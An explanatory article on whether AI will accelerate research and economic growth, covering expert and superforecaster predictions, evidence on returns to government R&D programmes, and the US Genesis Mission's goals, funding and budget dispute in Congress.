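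Productivity is an especially poor measure of faster research. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, said in November that AI seems to be changing how, and how fast, people innovate. Even if Warsh is right, the national accounts would barely show it yet. Statisticians value much research at what it costs, so a laboratory that makes twice as many discoveries on the same budget looks no more productive. A promising drug in Phase 2 trials has costs but no sales, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have no market price.

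### How long earlier technologies took

American factories began replacing steam engines with electric motors in the late 19th century, but the big productivity gains came only in the 1920s, about 40 years later. Onedio's *Yeni Motor, Eski Fabrika* retells the economic historian Paul David's 1990 explanation. Most owners put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine. Productivity rose once they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the factory around the flow of work.

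Computers followed a similar pattern in less time. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. About ten years later, after companies had reorganised their work around computers, American productivity growth rose to roughly 3% a year and stayed there until the early 2000s, when it slowed.

New technologies usually follow what economists call a productivity J-curve. Companies first spend money and time on training and new ways of working, which can make them look less productive, and the benefits come later. ChatGPT is four years old, and agents that can work alone for long periods have been common for about a year. Judging by electricity and computers, a large effect this soon would be surprising.

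However, the history of earlier technologies doesn't guarantee that AI will raise productivity. People remember electricity and computers because they succeeded, and a technology that never raised productivity would also have been missing from the statistics in its early years. Delo's *Uspeh umetne inteligence še ni uspeh gospodarstva* likewise argues that a delay proves neither that AI has failed nor that a jump in productivity will follow. AI is also spreading through computers that people already own, so its supporters have less reason to ask people to wait 40 years for results.

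The present figures should change people's minds only a little, as an example shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will transform the economy. They put the chance of seeing no clear effect by now at 80% if it will, and 95% if it won't. Seeing no clear effect should then lower their estimate from 50% to about 46%. If there were still no clear effect in 2035, when they might have put those chances at 20% and 90%, their estimate should fall from the original 50% to about 18%.

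## Forecasts by experts and surveys of the public

Nobody can measure what future AI will do for medicine or energy. A forecast turns people's judgement into a number with a date, which anyone can later compare with what happened. Forecasts add no new facts, but collecting many of them shows how much informed people disagree, and about what.

A common way to score a forecast is to take the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), subtract the probability the forecaster gave, and square the difference. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The score on a single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 10% chance should still happen one time in ten.

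Surveys of AI researchers have had problems that scoring can't fix. The answers depend on how the question is framed, who agrees to take part and which numbers people have seen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* notes that the researchers' median date for AGI moved from 2061 in an earlier survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. The researchers may have learned from recent progress or kept up an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. Surveying the same people repeatedly helps separate changes of mind from changes in who answers.

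### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the largest attempt to do this, a series of monthly surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers the second round, which was about science and medicine. In August and September 2025, 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks) answered it, along with 58 superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, and 1,022 members of the public. In spring 2026, the institute asked about AGI and longer software tasks, and it published the answers in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

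| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 60% | Similar | Similar |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Share of US electricity that AI uses in 2040 | 12% | 10% | Similar to experts |
| Year when AI can do 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
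| Year when most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |

The forecast on drugs is the most relevant to curing disease, but it's hard to translate into health because it measures a share of sales. The share could reach 45% without any more cures than before if AI became an ordinary laboratory tool. One very profitable drug could also change that share a lot. For 2030, the median expert expected only 5%. Some pessimists argued in 2025 that no AI-discovered drug had started Phase 3. Several have since reached that stage, but new drugs still have little time to build up sales by 2030.

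Experts also expected about 30% of papers in physics, materials science and medicine to involve AI in 2030, up from 3% in 2022. Some gave low numbers because they thought scientists would stop mentioning AI in abstracts, just as they no longer mention computers.

The Forecasting Research Institute misreported the answers to one of the panel's questions. It had described three scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of that year, that each one fitted best. It then reported the average answer of 23% for rapid progress as though this were the probability of rapid progress. The two can be very different. If every panellist is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", they may all think it has almost no chance of being the most popular answer. Readers objected under the institute's post *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected both the post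 and its report. The AGI date in the table is likewise a forecast of what the panel will believe, which may lag behind what AI can do.

For economic growth, the best source is a separate study the institute conducted with the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, somewhat more than the 1.7% to 2.0% in typical official and private forecasts.

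Karger and colleagues also asked about a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In this scenario, autonomous AI researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists expected economic growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050 in that case, whereas growth in the fast version of Jones and Tonetti's model approaches 10% by 2040. Experts disagreed mostly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how quickly AI would improve.

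### How the forecasts have done

Mathematics offers the clearest test so far. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. AI settled two of the seven problems in 2026, Navier–Stokes in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. The median expert's 2030 forecast therefore has a squared error of 0.64. The most optimistic quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, for an error of 0.25 or less, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 10% or less, for an error of 0.81 or more.

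Some pessimists on the panel gave low numbers because the Clay Mathematics Institute has to wait at least two years after publication before it awards a prize for solving one of the problems. But many also doubted that the current kind of AI could produce the new ideas these problems need. Optimists often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind, who said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. Pessimists mostly ignored the statement or distrusted company announcements in general. His timing turned out to be nearly right, although OpenAI published first.

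AI researchers' forecasts were no better. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd, who writes about AGI and is on the panel, had given a 7% chance of it happening by December 2027.

He compares several other forecasts with what happened. FrontierMath is a test of hard mathematical problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming. The forecasts for these two are Todd's own, and both were higher than most people's:

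| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | About 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
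| Effect on national output and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect |

The panel also had trouble with a near-term forecast. In a survey that began on April 20, 2026, experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks up to 3.4 hours long with 80% success. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3.1 hours.

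Todd attributes some of his own errors to expecting benchmark scores to rise by a similar number of points each year. Steady progress tends to multiply low scores, so a jump from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He also says he gave too much weight to the possibility that the faster progress seen since 2024 would fade.

Todd argued publicly in 2025 that AGI could arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in finding that others were too cautious. The errors in forecasts for 2025 alone look smaller. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* identifies one clear exception on benchmarks, a cybersecurity test on which the median forecast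 was 20 percentage points too low.

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would progress, especially in mathematics, but there is no sign yet that they have underestimated how fast it would affect the economy. In an earlier tournament with 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology. The panel's failure on the Millennium problems is therefore not a good reason to move every forecast about drugs or clean energy forward by a decade. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster explains his low forecast for self-driving cars by comparing AI's capabilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because each new city brings new regulations.

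Panellists' ratings of AI's future importance have risen somewhat. The institute asked them in 2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts.

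### Six years of AI progress in two

A much smaller study, METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), looked at whether automated research could make AI itself improve faster. The evaluation group METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 people with experience in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as much as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

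They measured this advance by "effective compute", which accounts for both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much power for the same performance, its effective compute is four times higher.

The median superforecaster put the probability at 8%, and the median expert at 20%. Both groups then estimated it again, assuming that AI already outperformed human researchers at open-ended research projects that take a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. Such evidence would therefore remove most of the disagreement between the two groups. Evidence that AI outperformed people at research tasks that take a day would not, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

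The 18% refers only to progress in AI. It is not a forecast of Amodei's compressed century, because nobody was asked whether medicine or energy research would speed up too. The closest question was about extreme effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. For each of the four such events, the median expert gave a probability above 18% and the median superforecaster gave one below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold acceleration, but a gap remained. The experts generally thought that so much acceleration would mean AGI had arrived and would cause enormous changes. The superforecasters expected technical obstacles, physical limits and human decisions to hinder such changes.

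There were only 18 participants, so replacing one or two of them could have changed the medians noticeably. METR chose experts who already worked on AI or on forecasting it, so they don't represent the field. METR treats the results as only suggestive.

### Would the US government build it?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, held a three-hour online workshop on whether a government project would come first. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part, some of whom had worked for the Department of Defense, the CIA or a national laboratory. Anderson-Samways and Delaney report the results in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*.

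Workshop participants had to assume that, by the end of 2035, somebody in the United States would build the first AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster. For the project to count as government-led, the government had to decide when training started and stopped, and acquire the finished model. Strict regulation did not count, and neither did buying the system from a company afterwards.

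On average, participants put the chance of a government-led project at 34%, divided like this:

| Form of project | Probability |
|---|---|
| The government coordinates several laboratories in a consortium | 14% |
| One company builds the system under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory builds it from start to finish | 4% |
| The government nationalises a company's project midway | 4% |
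| The government legally compels a company to build it | 3% |

The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Participants were very unsure, and on average they considered anything from 11% to 61% plausible.

Participants who leaned towards a government project cited competition with China and the US government's long history of backing risky technology. Those who leaned against it thought the government would rather support companies than replace them, or would move too slowly if the system arrived within a few years. Four participants noted that government laboratories were far behind the companies in computing power and especially in skilled staff. A consortium seemed most likely, partly because the government would not have to choose a single company, although two people doubted that rival companies could work together.

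The organisers also showed participants how often the US government had led earlier projects. According to the full report, *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, the share ranged from 23% for past advances in AI to 78% for megaprojects. Weighting all five groups of cases equally gave an estimate of 59%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts after seeing these figures, but only slightly. They evidently thought most of the historical cases were a poor match for AI, which companies already dominate.

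If the government led the project, participants on average saw a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence agencies would control it. Multiplying the averages gives roughly an 18% chance of a government-led project under a civilian department. Most people who hope for cures and clean energy have this kind of project in mind, but even a civilian project could have other priorities.

The workshop asked whether a government project would happen, not whether it would produce more benefits than companies would. The second question is much harder to forecast. If forecasters expect treatments to arrive sooner in futures with a national project, the reason might be that governments start such projects only when AI is already advancing quickly, and the project itself might add nothing. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a related problem with using AI to make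 these predictions. The best AI forecasters now equal top humans on ordinary questions, but about a year ago they did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), and researchers are still measuring how much they have improved.

### What the public expects and wants

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel in spring 2026 how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years. Among the public, 42.0% expected a somewhat or very positive effect, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. About 49% of the public thought AI would make people better at solving problems, while two-thirds thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Even so, experts and superforecasters in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) considered a major harmful event caused by AI more likely than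 not by 2050.

Other polls find the public less hopeful. When the Pew Research Center asked American adults a similar question in August 2024, only 17% expected a positive effect over 20 years. Part of the difference is that Pew let people answer "equally positive and negative", and about a third did. The institute's public sample also includes many people who had taken part in its earlier research, and they may be more interested in technology than most.

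People are more hopeful about AI in medicine than about AI in general. In the same Pew survey, 44% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, compared with 84% of AI experts. But "medical care" could mean shorter waits or better scans, so these answers don't measure how many people expect AI to cure cancer.

Support for building superhuman AI seems much weaker. In a poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought it should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, sponsored the poll. The 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI after proof of safety and people who would never accept it, so it doesn't show majority support for a permanent ban. A safe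 government project might win over the first group.

When pollsters ask about trust, they more often ask about regulating AI than about building it. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Americans were split almost evenly on whether to trust their own government to regulate AI, and a national project to build it would give that government considerably more responsibility.

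## What government research programmes have delivered

People who want a national AI project usually cite the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project or Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce COVID-19 vaccines. All four achieved most of what they set out to do. It is less clear how much such programmes benefit people beyond their stated goals, or whether an AI programme could repeat their success.

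### Four large programmes

| Programme | Goal | Cost at the time | Rough cost today | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Build an atomic bomb before Germany could | $2 billion | $35 billion | 3 years, 1942–45 | One test explosion, and two bombs dropped on Japan |
| Apollo | Land a man on the Moon and bring him back before 1970 | $26 billion | $260 billion | 8 years, 1961–69 | First landing in July 1969 |
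| Human Genome Project | Read the 3 billion letters of human DNA | $2.7 billion | $6.5 billion | 13 years, 1990–2003 | About 92% of the sequence, two years early |
| Operation Warp Speed | Deliver 300 million vaccine doses by January 2021 | $18 billion | $23 billion | 7 months to the first authorised vaccine | Two vaccines in December 2020, but only about 50 million doses distributed by the end of January |

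The Manhattan Project spent more than 80% of its budget on the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium, and about 4% on Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb. Nobody knew which way of enriching uranium would work best, so the project built plants for three methods at once.

Apollo was mostly an engineering programme too. NASA's budget rose from 0.9% of federal spending in 1961 to 4.4% in 1966, according to the working-paper version of *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023). About 411,000 people worked for the agency at the peak in 1965, roughly 90% of them employed by private contractors and under 2% by universities.

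In 1998 a private company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the human genome faster than the publicly funded Human Genome Project, which sped up in response. The public laboratories put new sequences online within a day, whereas Celera restricted the use of its data. The economist Heidi Williams later compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with other genes and found that Celera's restrictions had reduced later research and product development by 20–30%. This is some of the best evidence that public funding can spread the benefits of research more widely, but the benefit came from publishing the data, which a secret national project would not do.

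Operation Warp Speed shows how a government can speed up the slow steps after a discovery. Moderna settled its vaccine's design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Testing and manufacturing took the rest of the year. The US government backed several vaccines at once and paid companies to start production before they knew whether the trials would succeed. Pfizer took no US government money for development, but the government placed an advance order worth almost $2 billion. Pfizer's vaccine might have appeared at about the same time without the programme, so the government probably made more difference to Moderna's vaccine and to the number of doses.

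### What an AI project might lack

The people running these programmes knew fairly well what they had to make. By 1942, physicists had good reason to think a chain reaction in uranium was possible. Apollo's engineers could calculate the route to the Moon with 17th-century physics. Geneticists already had a method for reading DNA, and vaccine researchers knew from earlier coronaviruses which protein to target. Nobody has a comparable description of an AI that would cure Alzheimer's disease, and nobody knows how much computing power it would need.

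Three of the programmes were also simpler because they had a single buyer. The US government was the only customer for atomic bombs and Moon rockets, and it bought the first vaccine doses for the whole country. The genome project had nothing to sell. A government could be the only buyer of a superhuman AI system, but the medicines and power stations the system helped design would still have to suit many hospitals, insurers and power companies.

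Finally, each programme had a clear technical goal, though reaching such a goal doesn't guarantee the hoped-for benefits. When scientists completed a first draft of the human genome in 2000, President Clinton said it would revolutionise the treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". The project met its technical goal three years later, but most of those diseases still have no cure. Biologists gained an essential tool, but finding out what the genes do is a much longer job.

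These four are also a biased sample, because people remember the programmes that worked. In 1971, President Nixon called for cancer to receive "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom", and Congress greatly increased funding. The American cancer death rate kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because of better treatment and partly because fewer people smoke. The research has saved many lives, but more slowly than Nixon's comparison implied.

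Japan's Fifth Generation project is a closer match for AI. From 1982 to 1992, the government spent roughly $400 million on computers designed for automated reasoning. It trained many researchers and built working machines, but ordinary commercial computers improved so quickly that few people wanted the specialised ones. A government AI project today would face the same risk if private companies improved their systems faster.

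### Estimating the return on public research

Economists can study what public research has achieved on average, rather than judging a few famous programmes. This is difficult because governments may spend more on research when the economy is doing well, or when a promising technology has already appeared. Productivity could then rise after a budget increase even if the extra research achieved nothing.

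In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied why the research budgets of five US agencies changed between 1947 and 2019. They found 257 large changes in funding and read presidential speeches, congressional reports and newspapers to find the motive for each. They left out 46 changes that were reactions to the state of the economy, such as the extra medical research money in the 2009 stimulus. Most of the rest had long-term aims, like reaching the Moon or reducing deaths from heart disease.

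They then tracked productivity for 15 years after each change, controlling for earlier productivity, private research and share prices in industries such as technology and health. Share prices matter because investors may see a new technology coming before it affects output. Productivity changed little for several years after an increase in nondefence research, then rose slowly, and the effect became clear after 8 to 15 years. When the increase raised the government's stock of research by 1%, business productivity ended up about 0.2% higher.

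This sounds small, but the stock of public research is also small compared with the economy. The return on it is:

return = elasticity × output / research capital

Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that a 1% rise in nondefence research capital raises output by about 0.06%, an elasticity of 0.06, after removing the effect of roads, schools and other infrastructure built in the same years. Nondefence research capital has averaged 3.9% of national output, so the return is roughly 0.06 / 0.039, or 154%. An extra dollar of research capital therefore raises output by about $1.54 a year. Their own calculations give a range of 140% to 210%, which would make public research a very good investment. An earlier version of their paper, *The Returns to Government R&D*, gave a higher range of 150% to 300%.

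They found no clear effect from defence research. This could be because much of it is secret or aimed at developing particular products, while nondefence budgets pay for more basic research. The defence estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit, and a study of several rich countries by Enrico Moretti and colleagues did find one. Still, the lack of a clear effect is a reason for caution about a national AI project, which could well end up under military or intelligence control.

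The study's main weakness is that it covers only one country's history. Budgets rose sharply in the 1960s for reasons connected with the space race, and many other things changed in the same decade. The controls help, but they can't rule out every other explanation for changes in productivity 15 years later. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, discusses a second study, by Arnaud Dyèvre, that reaches a similar conclusion using data on individual companies and their patents. Dyèvre found that the decline in public research could explain about a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth since the war.

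### The Second World War and the space race

During the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development awarded more than 2,200 contracts for work on radar, penicillin, rockets and other technologies. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) collects the inventions the office funded and compares the places and technologies that received a lot of this research with those that received little, before and after the war.

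Places with more wartime research became centres of invention, with more technology companies and more jobs, and the effect lasted until at least the 1970s. Gross and Sampat think it lasted because inventors and companies attract each other, so an early advantage keeps growing. NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020) concludes from this work that a large programme with a practical mission can change the direction of technology for decades. But a comparison between places can't fully show how much the whole country gained, because an engineer who moved from Ohio to Massachusetts for a radar contract would count as a gain for Massachusetts without adding an inventor to the country.

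The space race gives a less encouraging result. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) examined whether NASA's spending made local industries grow or simply went to industries that were already growing. NASA looked for the most promising companies, so its choice of contractors could not answer this. Kantor and Whalley instead used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify the technologies a space programme needed. They then used American patents from before 1958 to find the counties and industries that already had those skills, and compared their growth with that of others until 1992.

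The industries that benefited from space spending grew by 35–50% in employment and capital, according to Florida State University (2026). But they didn't become much more productive, and neither neighbouring counties nor other industries in the same county gained noticeably. Each dollar of space spending raised local output by about $0.30, compared with $0.60 to $0.80 for ordinary government spending. The earlier working paper put the figure at $1.60, close to the benchmark it used for other government spending. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the method, but neither version found the large gains that admirers of Apollo often assume.

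In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said that Apollo had "cobbled together ideas that were already existing" and developed them faster. Whalley advised judging such a programme by how much one values its mission. On this view, a project to cure Alzheimer's disease would be worth funding for the value of a cure, and people should not count on it to benefit the rest of the economy.

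### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What it compares | Main result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | US productivity before and after changes in research budgets | Nondefence research returns 140–210% | Which programmes produced the gain |
| Gross and Sampat | Places and technologies with more or less wartime research | More invention and jobs until at least the 1970s | Losses in places that inventors left |
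| Kantor and Whalley | Industries with or without early space skills | $0.30 of local output per dollar spent | Gains at universities, outside manufacturing or across the whole country |

The figures of $0.30 and 140% conflict less than they appear to because they measure different things. Kantor and Whalley measure how much local manufacturing grew for each dollar NASA spent in the area, while Fieldhouse and Mertens measure how much output the whole economy gains each year from a larger stock of knowledge. If NASA's work led to better weather satellites that helped farmers everywhere, only the second method could detect that benefit.

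NASA received most of the extra money in the budget increases that Fieldhouse and Mertens studied, with medical research second, so their national result can't be reconciled with the county study by saying that medical and basic research pay off but space programmes don't. A comparison of counties probably misses some of NASA's benefits because they spread so widely, and the national estimate probably includes some growth that had other causes. The evidence that public research pays off on average is fairly strong, but applying the 140–210% figure to one very large project would be a mistake.

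Even if a national AI project were as productive as past nondefence research, most of its effect on the economy would come about a decade later. AI might shorten that delay by speeding up the research, but companies would still have to turn the discoveries into products and sell them.

### The claim about the genome

A much larger figure than any of these comes from the Human Genome Project. In his 2013 State of the Union address, President Obama said that every dollar spent on mapping the genome had returned $140 to the economy. The number came from a 2011 report by the research organisation Battelle, which calculated that an investment of $3.8 billion had produced $796 billion of economic output by 2010, a ratio of 141 to 1 after adjusting the investment for inflation. The foundation of Life Technologies, a company that sold DNA sequencing equipment, paid for the report.

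Critics of the report object that it counts economic activity as though it were all profit. Battelle added up genomics companies' sales, their suppliers' sales and their employees' spending. If a company spends $900,000 on wages and parts to make a sequencing machine and sells it for $1 million, this method counts the full $1 million plus the spending by suppliers and workers. But most of those workers and materials would otherwise have been useful elsewhere. The real gain is the company's profit plus the machine's value to the buyer above its price.

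The method also credits the public project with nearly the whole industry. Without the project, Celera or somebody else would have sequenced the genome eventually, perhaps a few years later and with more restrictions. The return on the public money is only the difference between those two histories. But a count of sales leaves out the value of better health, which could be large. The true return might therefore be excellent, but the 141 to 1 figure is almost no guide to it, and comparing that figure with Fieldhouse and Mertens's 140% would be wrong.

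### The Genesis Mission

The United States now runs a large public programme of this kind for AI, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on November 24, 2025 (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, Federal Register, 2025). The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and puts the Department of Energy in charge because the department runs 17 national laboratories with some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Soon after the order, the department set a ten-year target: American research and engineering should become twice as productive and have twice as much impact.

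At the centre is a shared computer system called the American Science and Security Platform. It is supposed to give researchers access to:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing
- AI models trained for particular sciences, and agents that can plan and run research
- scientific data collected by the government over decades
- robot laboratories that carry out experiments chosen by AI

The data may be the most distinctive part. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that studies science policy, points out that Brookhaven National Laboratory started the collection of protein structures that later trained AlphaFold. Private companies had little reason to build one, and nobody in the 1970s could have known what it would make possible. But scientific data often needs a lot of preparation before an AI can learn from it. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, said in November that teams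 had prepared hundreds of datasets and that a huge amount of work remained, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

In February 2026 the department published 26 challenges for the platform to help solve. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) reports that a few have numerical targets. One is to build nuclear reactors at least twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. Others are much vaguer, such as designing materials with predictable properties. Several concern nuclear weapons. The list grew to 33 in July, when other federal agencies joined. The additions include faster design of weapons components and better use of old data from space missions, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

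Researchers submitted more than 5,000 proposals to the first call, about two and a half times the department's previous record, Gil said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). The department chose 278 projects in July. Universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. By November the total had reached 297, or about 6% of the proposals. Many researchers want the money and computing power, but with funding being cut elsewhere, the number of proposals is weak evidence that AI is what their research most needs.

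Unlike the genome project, the mission does not automatically make its results public. MeriTalk reports that teams typically own what they invent, while the government gets the right to use it. Ownership gives companies a reason to take part and develop the inventions, but Williams's results on Celera suggest it could also slow other researchers.

### Pledges, awards and appropriations

Announcements about the mission mix several kinds of money:

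| Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and other partners | $2.5 billion | Pledged, much of it as computing power and access to AI models |
| Federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Committed, partly from budgets that Congress has not passed |
| 2025 budget law | $265 million | Appropriated, including $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency |
| Awards in December 2025 | $320 million | Awarded, partly under earlier programmes |
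| First call for projects | $293 million | Made available to research teams |
| White House request for 2027 | $1.2 billion | Rejected by both chambers |
| Senate draft for 2027 | About $468 million at most | Not law |

These amounts overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. For example, the 2025 budget law paid for part of the $320 million in awards. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that some of those awards came from competitions that opened in 2024, before the mission existed. No published figure shows how much the programme has spent.

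The partners' $2.5 billion is hard to value. In July, when the total was just over $800 million, the Department of Energy (2026) described it as a mixture of computing credits, AI models, expertise and direct funding. A company can value the credits it donates at list price, even if the computing costs it much less to provide. It may also gain future customers and access to the government's data. Researchers still benefit from the credits, but they can't spend them on laboratory staff.

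The agencies' commitments include research grants, datasets and the use of facilities, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). More than $1.3 billion of the total is Defense Department money for fiscal year 2027, for which Congress has not yet passed a budget. About $500 million more comes from the National Science Foundation, mostly for places to test AI-run experiments. It's unclear how much of the $5 billion the agencies would have spent on similar research anyway.

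Even if every pledge turned into useful research, the mission would be small for its goal of doubling the productivity of American research. Gil puts American spending on research and development, public and private, at $1 trillion a year, and all the pledges together come to less than 1% of one year's spending. At its peak, NASA received more than 0.7% of national output, and the same share today would be over $200 billion a year. The mission can reach its goal only if its tools spread to the many laboratories it does not fund.

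### The dispute in Congress

The executive order provided no money, so the mission depends on Congress. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the White House requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum computing office in the Energy Department, mainly to build AI supercomputers. Both chambers rejected the request. In November, the Senate's appropriations committee proposed up to $467.8 million for the mission's work across three existing offices. Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA* reports that the same draft would give the whole department $54.2 billion, so the mission would receive less than 1% of the total.

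As of early December, Congress had not settled the matter. A temporary law was keeping government spending at the previous year's level until December 11. None of the 12 annual spending bills had become law by the end of November, according to the International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. The main arguments were about the war with Iran, not AI. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the most likely result was another temporary law lasting until February or March. The Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, would then have more influence over the mission's budget.

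Scientists also worry that the mission could grow at the expense of other research. The same White House budget proposed $7.1 billion for the department's Office of Science, 13% less than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*. The cut, about $1.1 billion, is almost as much as the new AI office would have received. The budget also proposed reducing the National Science Foundation's funding from about $8.8 billion to $4 billion. In *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026), Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, welcomed the mission's grants but was concerned that they came alongside that cut.

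Gil disputes reports that the department is diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Even if he is right about existing grants, the historical estimates suggest that the proposed cuts would be a bad trade. Fieldhouse and Mertens found high returns from broad nondefence budgets that included a lot of basic research. AI would have to make the remaining research far more productive to make up for losing half of the National Science Foundation's budget. Congress has so far rejected the new office but has not passed a final budget for the foundation.

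### How to measure a doubling

The Institute for Progress supports the mission but thinks it has too many goals, noting that "the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26". It recommends choosing a handful of challenges and defining success for each. If the aim is cheaper electricity, for example, the department should say how much cheaper. The institute also wants the department to decide whether to prioritise the challenges or a general platform for scientists, since the two would need different staff and equipment.

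Gil has resisted choosing a single test of success. When a congressman asked him in December 2025 how to judge the mission, he listed its computing capacity, the size and quality of its datasets, the ability of its AI models to solve problems, and how many scientists use them. These measures are sensible for managing the programme, but all four could double without leading to any more discoveries, so they can't show whether research has become twice as productive.

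Counting papers would be a worse measure. The number of mathematics papers posted on arXiv roughly doubled in the year to September 2026, but few people would conclude that mathematics had achieved the mission's goal. Patent counts have a similar problem if AI makes patents easier to write. National productivity is closer to what matters, but research has taken 8 to 15 years to affect it, so even a complete success might not show up by the mission's deadline.

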